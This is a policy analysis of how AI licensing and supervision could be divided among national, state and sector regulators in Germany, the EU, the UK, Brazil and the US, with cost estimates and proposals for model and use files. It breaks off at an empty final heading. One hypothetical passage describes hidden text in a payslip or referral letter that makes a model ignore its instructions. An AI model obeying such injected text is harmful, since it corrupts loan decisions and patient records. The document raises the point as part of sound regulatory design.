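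The government had also accepted much of the states' argument in the bill itself, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It declined to make the federal data protection commissioner responsible for the most sensitive uses of AI, arguing that separate authorities would compete for scarce AI specialists, each build up the same skills, and perhaps interpret the law differently. The states had raised the same objections to having sixteen state authorities.

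The government rejected a single authority for all AI systems mainly because setting one up would have taken longer than the EU deadline allowed. That deadline had passed seven months before the bill reached parliament, although it was still reasonable to want to avoid further delay. Avoiding delay is a reason to start with existing authorities, but it doesn't help much in deciding which arrangement would work best in the long run. The government plans to evaluate the structure within three years.

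The states had asked for at least 12 months to set up supervision of their own public bodies. The government refused because the Network Agency would have had to supervise those bodies in the meantime, which raised the same constitutional doubts. Refusing the delay is much riskier than the American approach to radioactive materials, where the national regulator oversees them in a state until the state is ready to take over.

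Industry bodies were divided, partly according to what their members do. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), from the German AI association, put fragmented responsibilities in the states first among the problems to fix. The inspection companies also wanted uniform supervision, but with the sector procedures they already work under left in place. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), from the digital industry's association, called the arrangement pragmatic but warned of 16 different interpretations. Bitkom wanted the Network Agency to have binding ways to coordinate the states, which the government considers unconstitutional.

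In a resolution passed with the law, the Bundestag (2026) called for uniform supervision and for further work towards a single contact point, as far as the federal system allows. It didn't explain how to achieve this.

### What the official estimates cover

According to the printed bill, the law would cost public authorities about €49 million a year, with €33.1 million falling on the states, including their municipalities, and €15.9 million on the federation. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), an independent council that reviews the costs of federal bills, gives the same totals. The Network Agency would need 43 posts, 33.2 of them for specialist work and 9.8 for support such as personnel and IT.

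The table shows some of the larger or more relevant items. The bill gives staff time in minutes, and the last column converts the minutes to posts at 96,000 minutes per post per year, the rate implied by the bill's other figures.

| Authority and task | Yearly cost | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| States, market surveillance | €26.1 million | 172 |
| Network Agency, market surveillance | €5.8 million | 18 |
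| BaFin, market surveillance | €2.1 million | 20 |
| Network Agency, coordination centre | €0.4 million | 4 |
| Network Agency, complaints office | €0.4 million | 6 |

The state and federal figures cover different work, so they don't show that state supervision costs twice as much as federal supervision. The states check AI in many kinds of product and in their own public bodies, while the federal figure includes the sandbox, the complaints office and the coordination centre. The bill also contains no estimate of what a fully central system would cost. A central agency would still have to check toys and medical devices, so it would need many of the 172 people the states expect to employ.

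The estimates also leave out costs that the government attributes to the EU regulation itself, including much of the cost of sandboxes and of authorities' duties when they use high-risk AI. The official cost to business is zero for the same reason, though companies may still have to spend money to comply with the AI Act.

The state figures are particularly uncertain. The government surveyed states that carry out 76.5 percent of state market surveillance and scaled up the results. The Bundesrat replied that the states had been given too little time for a valid estimate, and that nobody yet knew how the supervision would work in practice. It especially objected to the estimate of €28,000 in one-off costs for all the states together, or €1,750 each. That seems far too low for states that have to choose or create an authority, adapt its computer systems and recruit staff. The government said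 it had no concrete evidence that the figure was wrong.

The Bundesrat also wanted the federation to pay. The federal government refused, because under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks. The states therefore preferred centralisation partly because it would have moved a large bill to the federation, but this doesn't weaken their argument about scarce specialists.

The most worrying figure may be the coordination centre's staffing. The centre is supposed to keep sixteen states from interpreting the rules differently, but it would get the equivalent of only four full-time staff to support the state authorities and several federal agencies. It can also hire outside experts, and the government expects it to need them because its own staff will often lack specialised knowledge.

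### When sixteen teams cost more than one

The extra cost of delegation depends heavily on how much work there is. An office that assesses AI needs people who understand the law, the models and how to test them, even if it gets only a few cases a year. The bill's figures for three federal agencies imply that one specialist post costs between €185,000 and €195,000 a year, including overheads.

Suppose every office needs at least five specialists, and each specialist costs €190,000 a year. Sixteen offices then employ at least 80 specialists and cost at least €15.2 million a year. If the national workload needs only 20 specialists, one agency could do the same work for €3.8 million. But if the workload needs 160 specialists and the states share it equally, each office has enough work for ten, and sixteen offices cost the same as one agency, €30.4 million.

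States differ in population, so some extra cost would remain even with a heavy workload. Bremen, with less than 1 percent of Germany's population, would probably need only one or two of the 160 specialists but would have to employ five.

The European Commission estimates that centralising some AI supervision would more than halve the staff needed. That fits this pattern, because the work concerns a small number of large companies. Small states could also share an office. The Bundesrat suggested studying a system in which one authority tests a product and all the others accept the result. The government declined to give that study to the coordination centre and hadn't decided whether the states could legally make such tests binding on one another.

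Repeated applications add to the cost when each office's licence is valid only locally. The bill values a senior official's time at about €68 an hour. If one assessment takes 300 hours, it costs about €20,000, and sixteen cost about €325,000. A shared form and a shared test report would save much of this, but the applicant would still have to answer questions from sixteen offices.

Training is also more expensive in small teams. A national agency can run one course for everybody, but each office has to keep paying its staff while they attend. When one of five specialists leaves, the office loses a fifth of its capacity until a replacement is ready. This was a serious problem in Mississippi's radiation programme, even though the field changes slowly.

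### Fees when licences move to the states

Delegation can also raise costs for licensees who stay with the national agency. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, relies largely on fees and has found that as more states take over licensing, fewer federal licensees remain and their fees rise. Some of the NRC's costs, such as writing national regulations, don't fall when a state takes over. Its oversight work also grows, because every new state programme needs reviews and support.

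Indiana gives an idea of the size of the effect. In March 2026 the NRC had 1,824 specific licences for radioactive materials. Indiana's agreement covered 213, which would leave about 1,611. If all the licensees had been sharing a fixed cost equally, each of the remaining ones would now have to pay 13 percent more. (Actual fees depend on the type of licence, so this isn't a forecast of anyone's bill.)

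This could encourage more states to leave, since each departure makes staying with the national agency a little more expensive for the rest. The last to remain might well be the states least able to afford their own programme, and their licensees would be paying for national work that benefits the whole country.

An AI regime would have the same difficulty if it relied on fees. The national agency would have to design tests, keep the register and review the state offices, but the states would collect the fees from most of the hospitals and employers. If the agency licensed only frontier developers, perhaps ten companies would pay for the supervision of thousands of others. They could probably afford it, but it would be hard to justify. Funding the shared work from general taxation, or from a fixed share of every state licence fee, would avoid this.

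Fees also affect how independent an office is. The German bill spares taxpayers by passing BaFin's AI costs on to the financial industry, which BaFin supervises. Relying on fees is less of a risk to independence for a national regulator with many fee payers than for a small state office that gets much of its income from one large developer.

### What delegation saves

The savings come mainly from using inspectors and offices that already exist. A state inspector checking a medical device can examine its AI on the same visit, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prepare for a second inspection by another authority. Neither the bill nor the government's replies give a figure for these savings, so it isn't clear whether Germany's arrangement saves money overall.

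In the example where the country needs only 20 specialists, sixteen offices cost €11.4 million a year more than one agency. At the bill's rate of about €47 an hour for state inspectors' time, a combined visit that saves 20 hours saves about €940. The country would need roughly 12,000 such visits a year to cover the difference, far more than 20 specialists could handle. Counting the companies' own savings would reduce that number, but those savings would have to be very large to change the result.

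In the simplest case, the sixteen offices cost no more than the single agency if there is enough work for 160 specialists, and even a modest number of combined visits would then make delegation cheaper. Checking AI in ordinary products could plausibly produce that much work, but licensing the few frontier models almost certainly would not.

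## Can sector regulators license AI in their own fields?

Sector regulators can probably license AI in medical devices and banks better than a new AI agency could. Germany used much the same reasoning when it left product authorities in charge of AI in the products they already check. But these regulators can't easily license the general-purpose models inside the products, because each is responsible only for its own field.

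### The case for existing regulators

Regulators who know a field can also recognise harm in it. *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026) describes a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists read the mammograms of half the women, while an algorithm with human review read the rest. Screening with the algorithm detected 29 percent more cancers without increasing false alarms. To license such a tool, an official has to judge whether the trial was sound, which cancers the algorithm finds and how a false alarm harms a patient. Health regulators routinely make such judgements, but an expert on language models might not know how to.

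Sector regulators also have strong powers over the firms they license. A bank supervisor can threaten to withdraw a bank's permission to operate, which is a much stronger deterrent than a fine from an AI agency.

A sector regulator can also hold old and new technology to the same standard. A bank that unlawfully rejects borrowers does the same damage whether it uses a spreadsheet or a language model. If a separate agency licensed only the language model, the bank might keep a worse method to avoid applying for a license.

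### One model in a bank, a hospital and a car

Suppose a developer sells one model to three customers. A bank uses it to assess loan applications, a hospital to summarise patients' records, and a carmaker to interpret drivers' spoken instructions. The financial supervisor checks whether the bank turns down reliable borrowers from some groups. The health regulator checks whether the summaries leave out allergies, and the vehicle authority checks whether the model misinterprets instructions when the car is moving fast. All three approve, and each may be right about the use it checked.

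A researcher then discovers that text hidden in a document can make the model ignore its instructions. A loan applicant could hide such text in a payslip, and hidden text in a referral letter could corrupt a patient's summary. The financial supervisor learns of the payslip problem and orders the bank to stop using the model. But it has no authority over the developer, and it may not know that the hospital uses the same model.

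Some dangers don't arise in any of the three uses. None of the three agencies would normally ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that has nothing to do with loans, medical records or cars. They would also have little reason to check whether the developer protects the model from theft.

Requiring every sector regulator to examine the whole model would spread scarce specialists even more thinly, and different regulators could order the developer to make incompatible changes to it.

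### A file for the model and a file for each use

A better remedy is to divide the application into two files, with a different agency responsible for each.

| | Model file | Use file |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits it | The developer | The company that sells or runs the product |
| Who assesses it | A central AI agency | The sector regulator |
| Main contents | Training, dangerous capabilities, security, known weaknesses | Purpose, test results in realistic conditions, human checks, the model's version number |
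| What the agency can stop | The model | That use of it |

A product needs both approvals, since a model that is safe enough to release may still be useless at summarising medical records. In the example, the financial supervisor would report the hidden-text problem to the central agency. The agency would order the developer to fix it. It would also find every use file that lists the same version of the model, and warn the health and vehicle regulators. Each regulator would decide whether the use it oversees could continue until the problem was fixed.

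Sharing the model file would also save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 regulated products run on ten models, checking a model takes 300 hours, and checking a use takes 50. Sector regulators would need 350,000 hours if they examined the model afresh for every product. All the agencies together would need 53,000 if each model were checked once and its file shared.

Updates could use up much of that saving. If each developer releases four new versions in the following year, and agencies recheck every product that runs on each version, they will need another 212,000 hours. If only one in ten of those product checks is necessary, they will need 32,000 hours. The central agency should therefore publish what has changed in each version, so that sector regulators can recheck only the uses that the changes might affect.

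Aviation regulators already divide approval this way. A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, while an airline needs a separate operator certificate for its crews, maintenance and procedures. In the EU, a central agency certifies designs and national authorities issue most operator certificates. If a design proves unsafe, the agency responsible for it can order every airline flying the aircraft to correct the problem.

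Aviation also shows how a shared approval can spread a mistake. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the plane in 2019. European officials insisted on their own review before they let it fly again. Sector regulators would need the right to test a model themselves when they doubt the central file.

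Medicines regulation offers a way to protect trade secrets. A company that makes a drug ingredient can send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a confidential "master file". With that company's permission, a drug maker can refer to the file in its own application without seeing the secret parts. In the same way, an AI developer could disclose its training methods to a regulator without revealing them to a hospital's software supplier.

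However, the FDA reviews a master file only when somebody applies to sell a medicine that depends on it, and it doesn't approve or reject the file itself. A review at that stage would be too late for a frontier model, which can do damage before any bank or hospital builds it into a product, so the central agency would have to license the model itself. For less capable models, registering the file might be enough.

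### How much of this the EU has

The EU AI Act requires something like a model file, but not a licence for the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models, and give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

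National authorities may still struggle to get information about general-purpose models. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks this information, it can ask the AI Office for help. According to the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, the Office then has 30 days to supply whatever the Office itself considers relevant. A health regulator that disagrees about what is relevant has no obvious way to obtain more.

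The Act also requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. If another company turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help with documents and testing. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may convert the system in that way.

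The Act relies heavily on sector bodies to oversee the uses of AI. The European Commission's *Article 74* makes product authorities and financial supervisors responsible by default for the high-risk AI in their own fields throughout the EU, which is the division Germany chose. A member state may choose another authority in either case, provided that it coordinates with the sector's own.

These authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data its provider used to train and test it. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests have not settled the question.

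### Private assessors with public powers

Some products can't go on sale without a certificate from a notified body, a state-approved assessor that is often a private company. Of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometrics can require such an assessment.

A medical device with high-risk AI goes through the usual procedure for devices, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. This single procedure avoids the split between device and software that worried the German government. But manufacturers choose and pay their assessor, and a certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a lenient assessor could attract business from everywhere.

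The 2026 amendments are meant to ensure that assessors understand AI as well as the product. The European Parliament and Council introduced codes that specify what each body may assess. Some codes are for the product law and others are for the technology, such as image-processing systems, generative AI or agents. A company that has tested pacemakers for decades would therefore need to show separately that it can assess a chatbot.

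There may not be enough qualified assessors in time. Bodies approved under existing product laws can assess high-risk AI for now if they have already met certain requirements, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks the approval procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to approve the assessors and assess all the devices before the duties apply in August 2028, which the association thinks is unlikely to be enough. Its members would benefit from an easier approval process, but the warning is believable given the long delays in appointing national AI authorities.

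### Machinery leaves the AI Act

In 2026 the EU went further with machinery and moved regulation of its AI almost entirely to sector law. Under the original AI Act, a maker of factory robots would have had to follow both that Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Now the European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

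This gives manufacturers a single set of rules, but the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* from KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards. *AI Omnibus deal*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the amendment pushes this AI towards machinery rules and away from the Act's common ones.

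The objection is stronger for the long term than for 2028. The Commission has to match the AI Act's level of protection when it writes the machinery rules, but if legislators later strengthen the Act, someone will have to notice and update the machinery rules to match. The link is looser for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes rules for aircraft.

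Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, but other exceptions may follow. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act, so that it can limit duplicate duties. Each exception may be reasonable, but together they could put similar AI in lifts, toys and robots under noticeably different rules.

### Britain relies on the regulators it has

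Britain has gone furthest in relying on sector regulators. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed that existing regulators supervise AI in their own fields, and the Labour government that followed kept this approach. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* explains that the original plan expected regulators to use their enforcement powers, while Labour's 2025 action plan encouraged them to promote AI innovation. In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

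At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities related to AI, but this is not a licensing system. Three of the regulators, those for communications, data protection and equality, gave evidence to Parliament's human rights committee in February 2026. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or require approval in advance, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

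The regulators thought that the law already covered most AI discrimination and that their main problem was funding. The equality regulator's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35 percent cut. A government that assigns AI oversight to existing regulators without funding it may therefore get very little supervision. Some fields also lack a regulator with clear authority. A witness told the committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that education regulators have no explicit responsibility for the technology schools use.

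Committee members were interested in a dedicated AI regulator, and Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. The regulators preferred a body to coordinate them, because AI has so many uses. The medicines comparison fits a diagnostic tool better than a general-purpose model, because a medicines regulator licenses products with a defined purpose. But a coordinating body alone wouldn't give anyone authority over a general-purpose model.

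Four British regulators already work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020. Informal contact becomes harder as the group grows, because four regulators form six pairs but 13 form 78. A central coordinator would reduce those 78 links to 13. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted regulators to have legal routes for sharing information so that big companies couldn't go forum shopping or play one regulator off against another.

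The regulatory gap at the model level remained in late 2026. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the UK government left an AI bill out of its legislative programme in May and instead proposed powers to let companies test products under supervision. The human rights committee later called for an AI bill. In autumn debates on a cybersecurity bill, the government was resisting a single cybersecurity regulator, while a member of the House of Lords sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*).

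On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the Institute. Britain therefore has specialists who could assess a model file, but developers don't need their approval.

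### Brazil's proposed coordinator

A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024, PL 2338/2023, would have an existing agency, the national data protection authority (ANPD), coordinate a system of AI regulators. Sector agencies would still regulate their own fields, and the ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator. This would fill gaps like the one in British schools. However, the ANPD specialises in personal data and would need quite different experts to assess frontier models well.

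The Senate authorised the creation of this system but did not order it, as Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara* explains. Senators feared that an order would be unconstitutional, because only Brazil's president may propose new government bodies. The coordinator's role would therefore depend on the president's cooperation even after the bill passed.

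The bill has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber's president promised a vote in June 2026, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026). On 5 November the responsible committee was still waiting for its lead member's opinion and the Chamber had set no date for a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Any amendment would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the bill would take effect only two years after publication.

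Deputies are also considering a narrower bill, PL 762/2026, which focuses on sectors where an AI error could kill people or deprive them of rights or essential services. It would burden ordinary software less, but relying on a list of critical sectors raises the same difficulty when one model serves all of them.

### Two agencies, one pathogen register

Two sector agencies in the United States have long shared one register. They run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before it can have them, and an agency can refuse, so registration works as a licence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, covers pathogens that threaten people. The agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) covers those that threaten animals and plants.

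Some pathogens, such as the anthrax bacterium, threaten both people and animals. A laboratory that works with one of these applies to either agency, but not both. The agencies have matching regulations and share a registration form, so the laboratory should face the same requirements whichever it chooses.

Matching rules weren't enough to make the oversight consistent. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that the programme had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents, which risked uneven enforcement. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), which covered 276 laboratories, found that the agencies also had no joint plan for staffing and training and hadn't formally assessed which activities were most dangerous. Some experts and laboratories worried that inspections were missing the biggest risks.

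The auditors were also concerned about independence, because the CDC and APHIS run laboratories of their own. The agencies had already agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories, but they lacked proper controls to make sure this happened. They introduced a joint procedure in December 2017 and now check before and after each inspection that the agreement is being followed. A health ministry that runs hospitals and licenses their AI would have the same conflict of interest, and could also swap inspections with another regulator.

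Other corrections took longer. By September 2020 the agencies had developed 12 joint courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones. They were also using each laboratory's registration details and past breaches to decide where to inspect most closely. A shared computer system helped them move staff where they needed them. They eventually carried out all 11 of the 2017 recommendations. This shows that two agencies can fix a poorly coordinated system, though it took them nearly three years even with only a few hundred laboratories to oversee.

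An AI regime could borrow the rule for overlapping cases. If an app sells health insurance and also gives medical advice, one regulator could take the application and consult the other, so the company would apply only once. The rule is less useful for the underlying model. Either American agency can regulate an anthrax laboratory because both employ people who understand dangerous pathogens, but an insurance supervisor and a health regulator might both lack staff who could assess a frontier model.

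## Should US states administer a federal AI licence?

US states could usefully help enforce a federal law on frontier AI, but the country would gain little by having them license frontier models. As of December 2026, there is no federal licence for states to administer. The main binding safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, come from California, New York and Illinois. Each state wrote its own law and relies on its own officials, and no federal agency reviews their work.

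### What three states already require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to protect employees who report dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can sue those that break the law.

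New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that they must register, file a disclosure statement at least every other year and pay a fee.

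New York requires companies to register but not to obtain a licence. A new office called DIGIT runs the scheme within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The state can also act against a company that fails to register, though The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

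Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

The California and New York laws both cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and both define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. New York and Illinois have not yet enforced their laws, so there is almost no evidence on how different states treat the same company.

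### What Washington has proposed

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would be hard to reconcile with a licence. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would already override some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the three is a statute. They may still have had some effect, since Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original.

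Congress has been more cautious about overriding the states. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI, while letting states regulate how people use it. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the audit reports, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

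Seven weeks later the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill with narrower limits on state law. Under the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This too is a registration, although the wording suggests a licence, because the developer only has to file the statement and pay a fee, and no official has to approve it.

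| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Statement at least every two years | Statement every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
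| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The bill does contain a licence, but for assessors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer was limiting catastrophic risk enough. The bill therefore delegates the hardest part of the work to private organisations that the developers choose, and the states get none of it. (A public body such as New York's new evaluation centre at Binghamton University could perhaps apply for one of these licences, if it could prove its independence from the industry.)

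The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and assessment reports, and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would lose the power to impose their own new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban would cover any state requirement that developers register or get approval before training or releasing a model. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

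The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first. Trahan is rewriting it so that states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

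Democrats won both chambers in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass the revision in the House without Obernolte. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance, and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto.

Two other proposals come closer to preventing dangerous models from being built. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. A ban would need inspectors, but states would have no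 applications to handle while it lasted.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. The outline is not yet a bill, but the blocking power would work much like a licence if developers had to wait for the government's decision before training. Evaluators inside a laboratory would see its most sensitive systems, which is a reason to have one small national team rather than fifty state teams.

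### Partners, charters or a single regulator

The law professor David Rubenstein makes the broadest case for involving the states. He argues that because Americans disagree on how to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, a single national regulator would impose one answer on everyone, and it might be the wrong one. He wants federal and state institutions to work together in some areas and separately in others. This would cause friction, but he thinks too little friction can be as dangerous as too much when a technology is changing society quickly. Hung also favours cooperation, proposing federal minimum standards, joint rulemaking and waivers for states. Congress can't order states to take part, but it could offer them agreements like the ones it uses for radioactive materials.

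Congress seems to have learned from what states tried first, which is some evidence for the states' case. The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline as New York and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, and its yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois.

State experimentation is a better argument for state laws than for state administration of a federal licence. A state administering the licence has to apply the federal test for dangerous models, so it can't replace that test with its own. Congress could let states try new tests alongside the official one, as long as the results didn't decide who got a licence.

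*A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane, 2025), by two writers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes that developers choose among optional "AI charters" offered by the federal government and the states. The proposal is modelled on American company law, under which a firm can incorporate in Delaware and do business throughout the country. A developer that met a charter's conditions on matters such as transparency and child safety would get some protection from lawsuits, and other states couldn't impose stricter rules on the issues the charter covered. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, for example, California would have to accept the Texas rules on those issues.

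A charter would give a developer one set of rules on those issues without forcing every state to agree on them first. States would also have a reason to drop requirements that achieve nothing, since developers could go elsewhere. Unlike a licence, a charter is optional, so a developer without one could still operate under the ordinary state laws.

A state could also attract developers by dropping requirements that matter. Hodges and Cochrane would add minimum federal protections to prevent this, but someone would have to check that each state enforced them. American banks already choose between state and federal charters, and state examiners have been more lenient than federal ones. The comparison with Delaware is also imperfect, because Delaware's rules mostly govern relations between a company's managers and shareholders who chose to invest, whereas people in California wouldn't have chosen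 the Texas charter.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that frontier models are a national matter. The strongest version of this argument is that a model reaches every state at once and its worst dangers, such as help with building a weapon, cross state borders, so one state shouldn't be able to accept that danger for the other 49 or deny them the benefits. Some defenders of state power partly agree. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who wrote a frontier AI bill for his state, told a panel in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

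The industry's economic argument is weaker for frontier models. On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That may be true of AI rules in general, but a company with $1 billion to spend on AI can afford to comply with three state laws. CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is little evidence of what frontier rules cost.

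Others would make federal law a floor, so that states could add to it but not weaken it. People in a state with a good law would then lose nothing if Congress passed a weak one or failed to update it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

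A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, works well for reporting duties, since a developer can meet a 72-hour deadline in New York without changing anything for users in Ohio. It would work badly for a licence, because one state's refusal could keep a federally approved model off the market nationwide. It can also be hard to tell which law is stricter. New York requires developers to write a risk summary every quarter, while the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to get an outside assessment every six months. Somebody would have to decide which protects people better, and Broadband Breakfast notes that this is an open question in Trahan's revision.

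### Could a state hire the people?

New York is the best test available. Its governor announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. This looks late, though WRFA reports that other staff at the financial regulator with AI and cybersecurity experience were already working on it and that more hires would follow. The Binghamton centre, which will help DIGIT review safety frameworks, has $55 million in donations and capital.

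New York can probably build one competent team. Fifty centres on that scale would cost $2.75 billion, about nine times the $300 million over three years that the Great American AI Act would have authorised for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Small states wouldn't need centres that large, but specialists would still be scarce.

The federal centre and Binghamton could settle much of this by testing the same models, including some with planted weaknesses, and comparing what each team found. They would need to repeat the exercise for several years, because state radiation programmes got into trouble after experienced people left. If New York's team kept up with the federal centre, that would be good evidence that a few large states could assess frontier models, but little evidence about small states such as Wyoming.

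### Could states see the secret evidence?

A reviewer checking whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may need classified information about how such weapons work. The federal government already gives security clearances to some state officials who work on terrorism. It would probably be reluctant to clear reviewers in fifty AI offices, and each extra office would be another place secrets could leak from.

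The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by giving state attorneys general redacted assessment reports. Only the Commerce Department and the US attorney general could demand the full versions. A state attorney general who thought a developer had removed too much could ask the department to review the redactions, and the department would have 30 days to decide. This access is probably enough for a lawsuit over a missing report, but an official deciding whether a model was safe would need the full version.

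How much this matters depends on how often classified evidence changes the decision, and there are no public figures on that. A federal agency could find out by having reviewers without clearances assess the same models as cleared reviewers, using only the unclassified evidence. If the two groups disagreed in only one case in fifty, states could handle ordinary applications and refer suspicious ones to Washington. If they disagreed in one case in five, a state licence would often rest on incomplete evidence.

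### Who acts when Washington doesn't?

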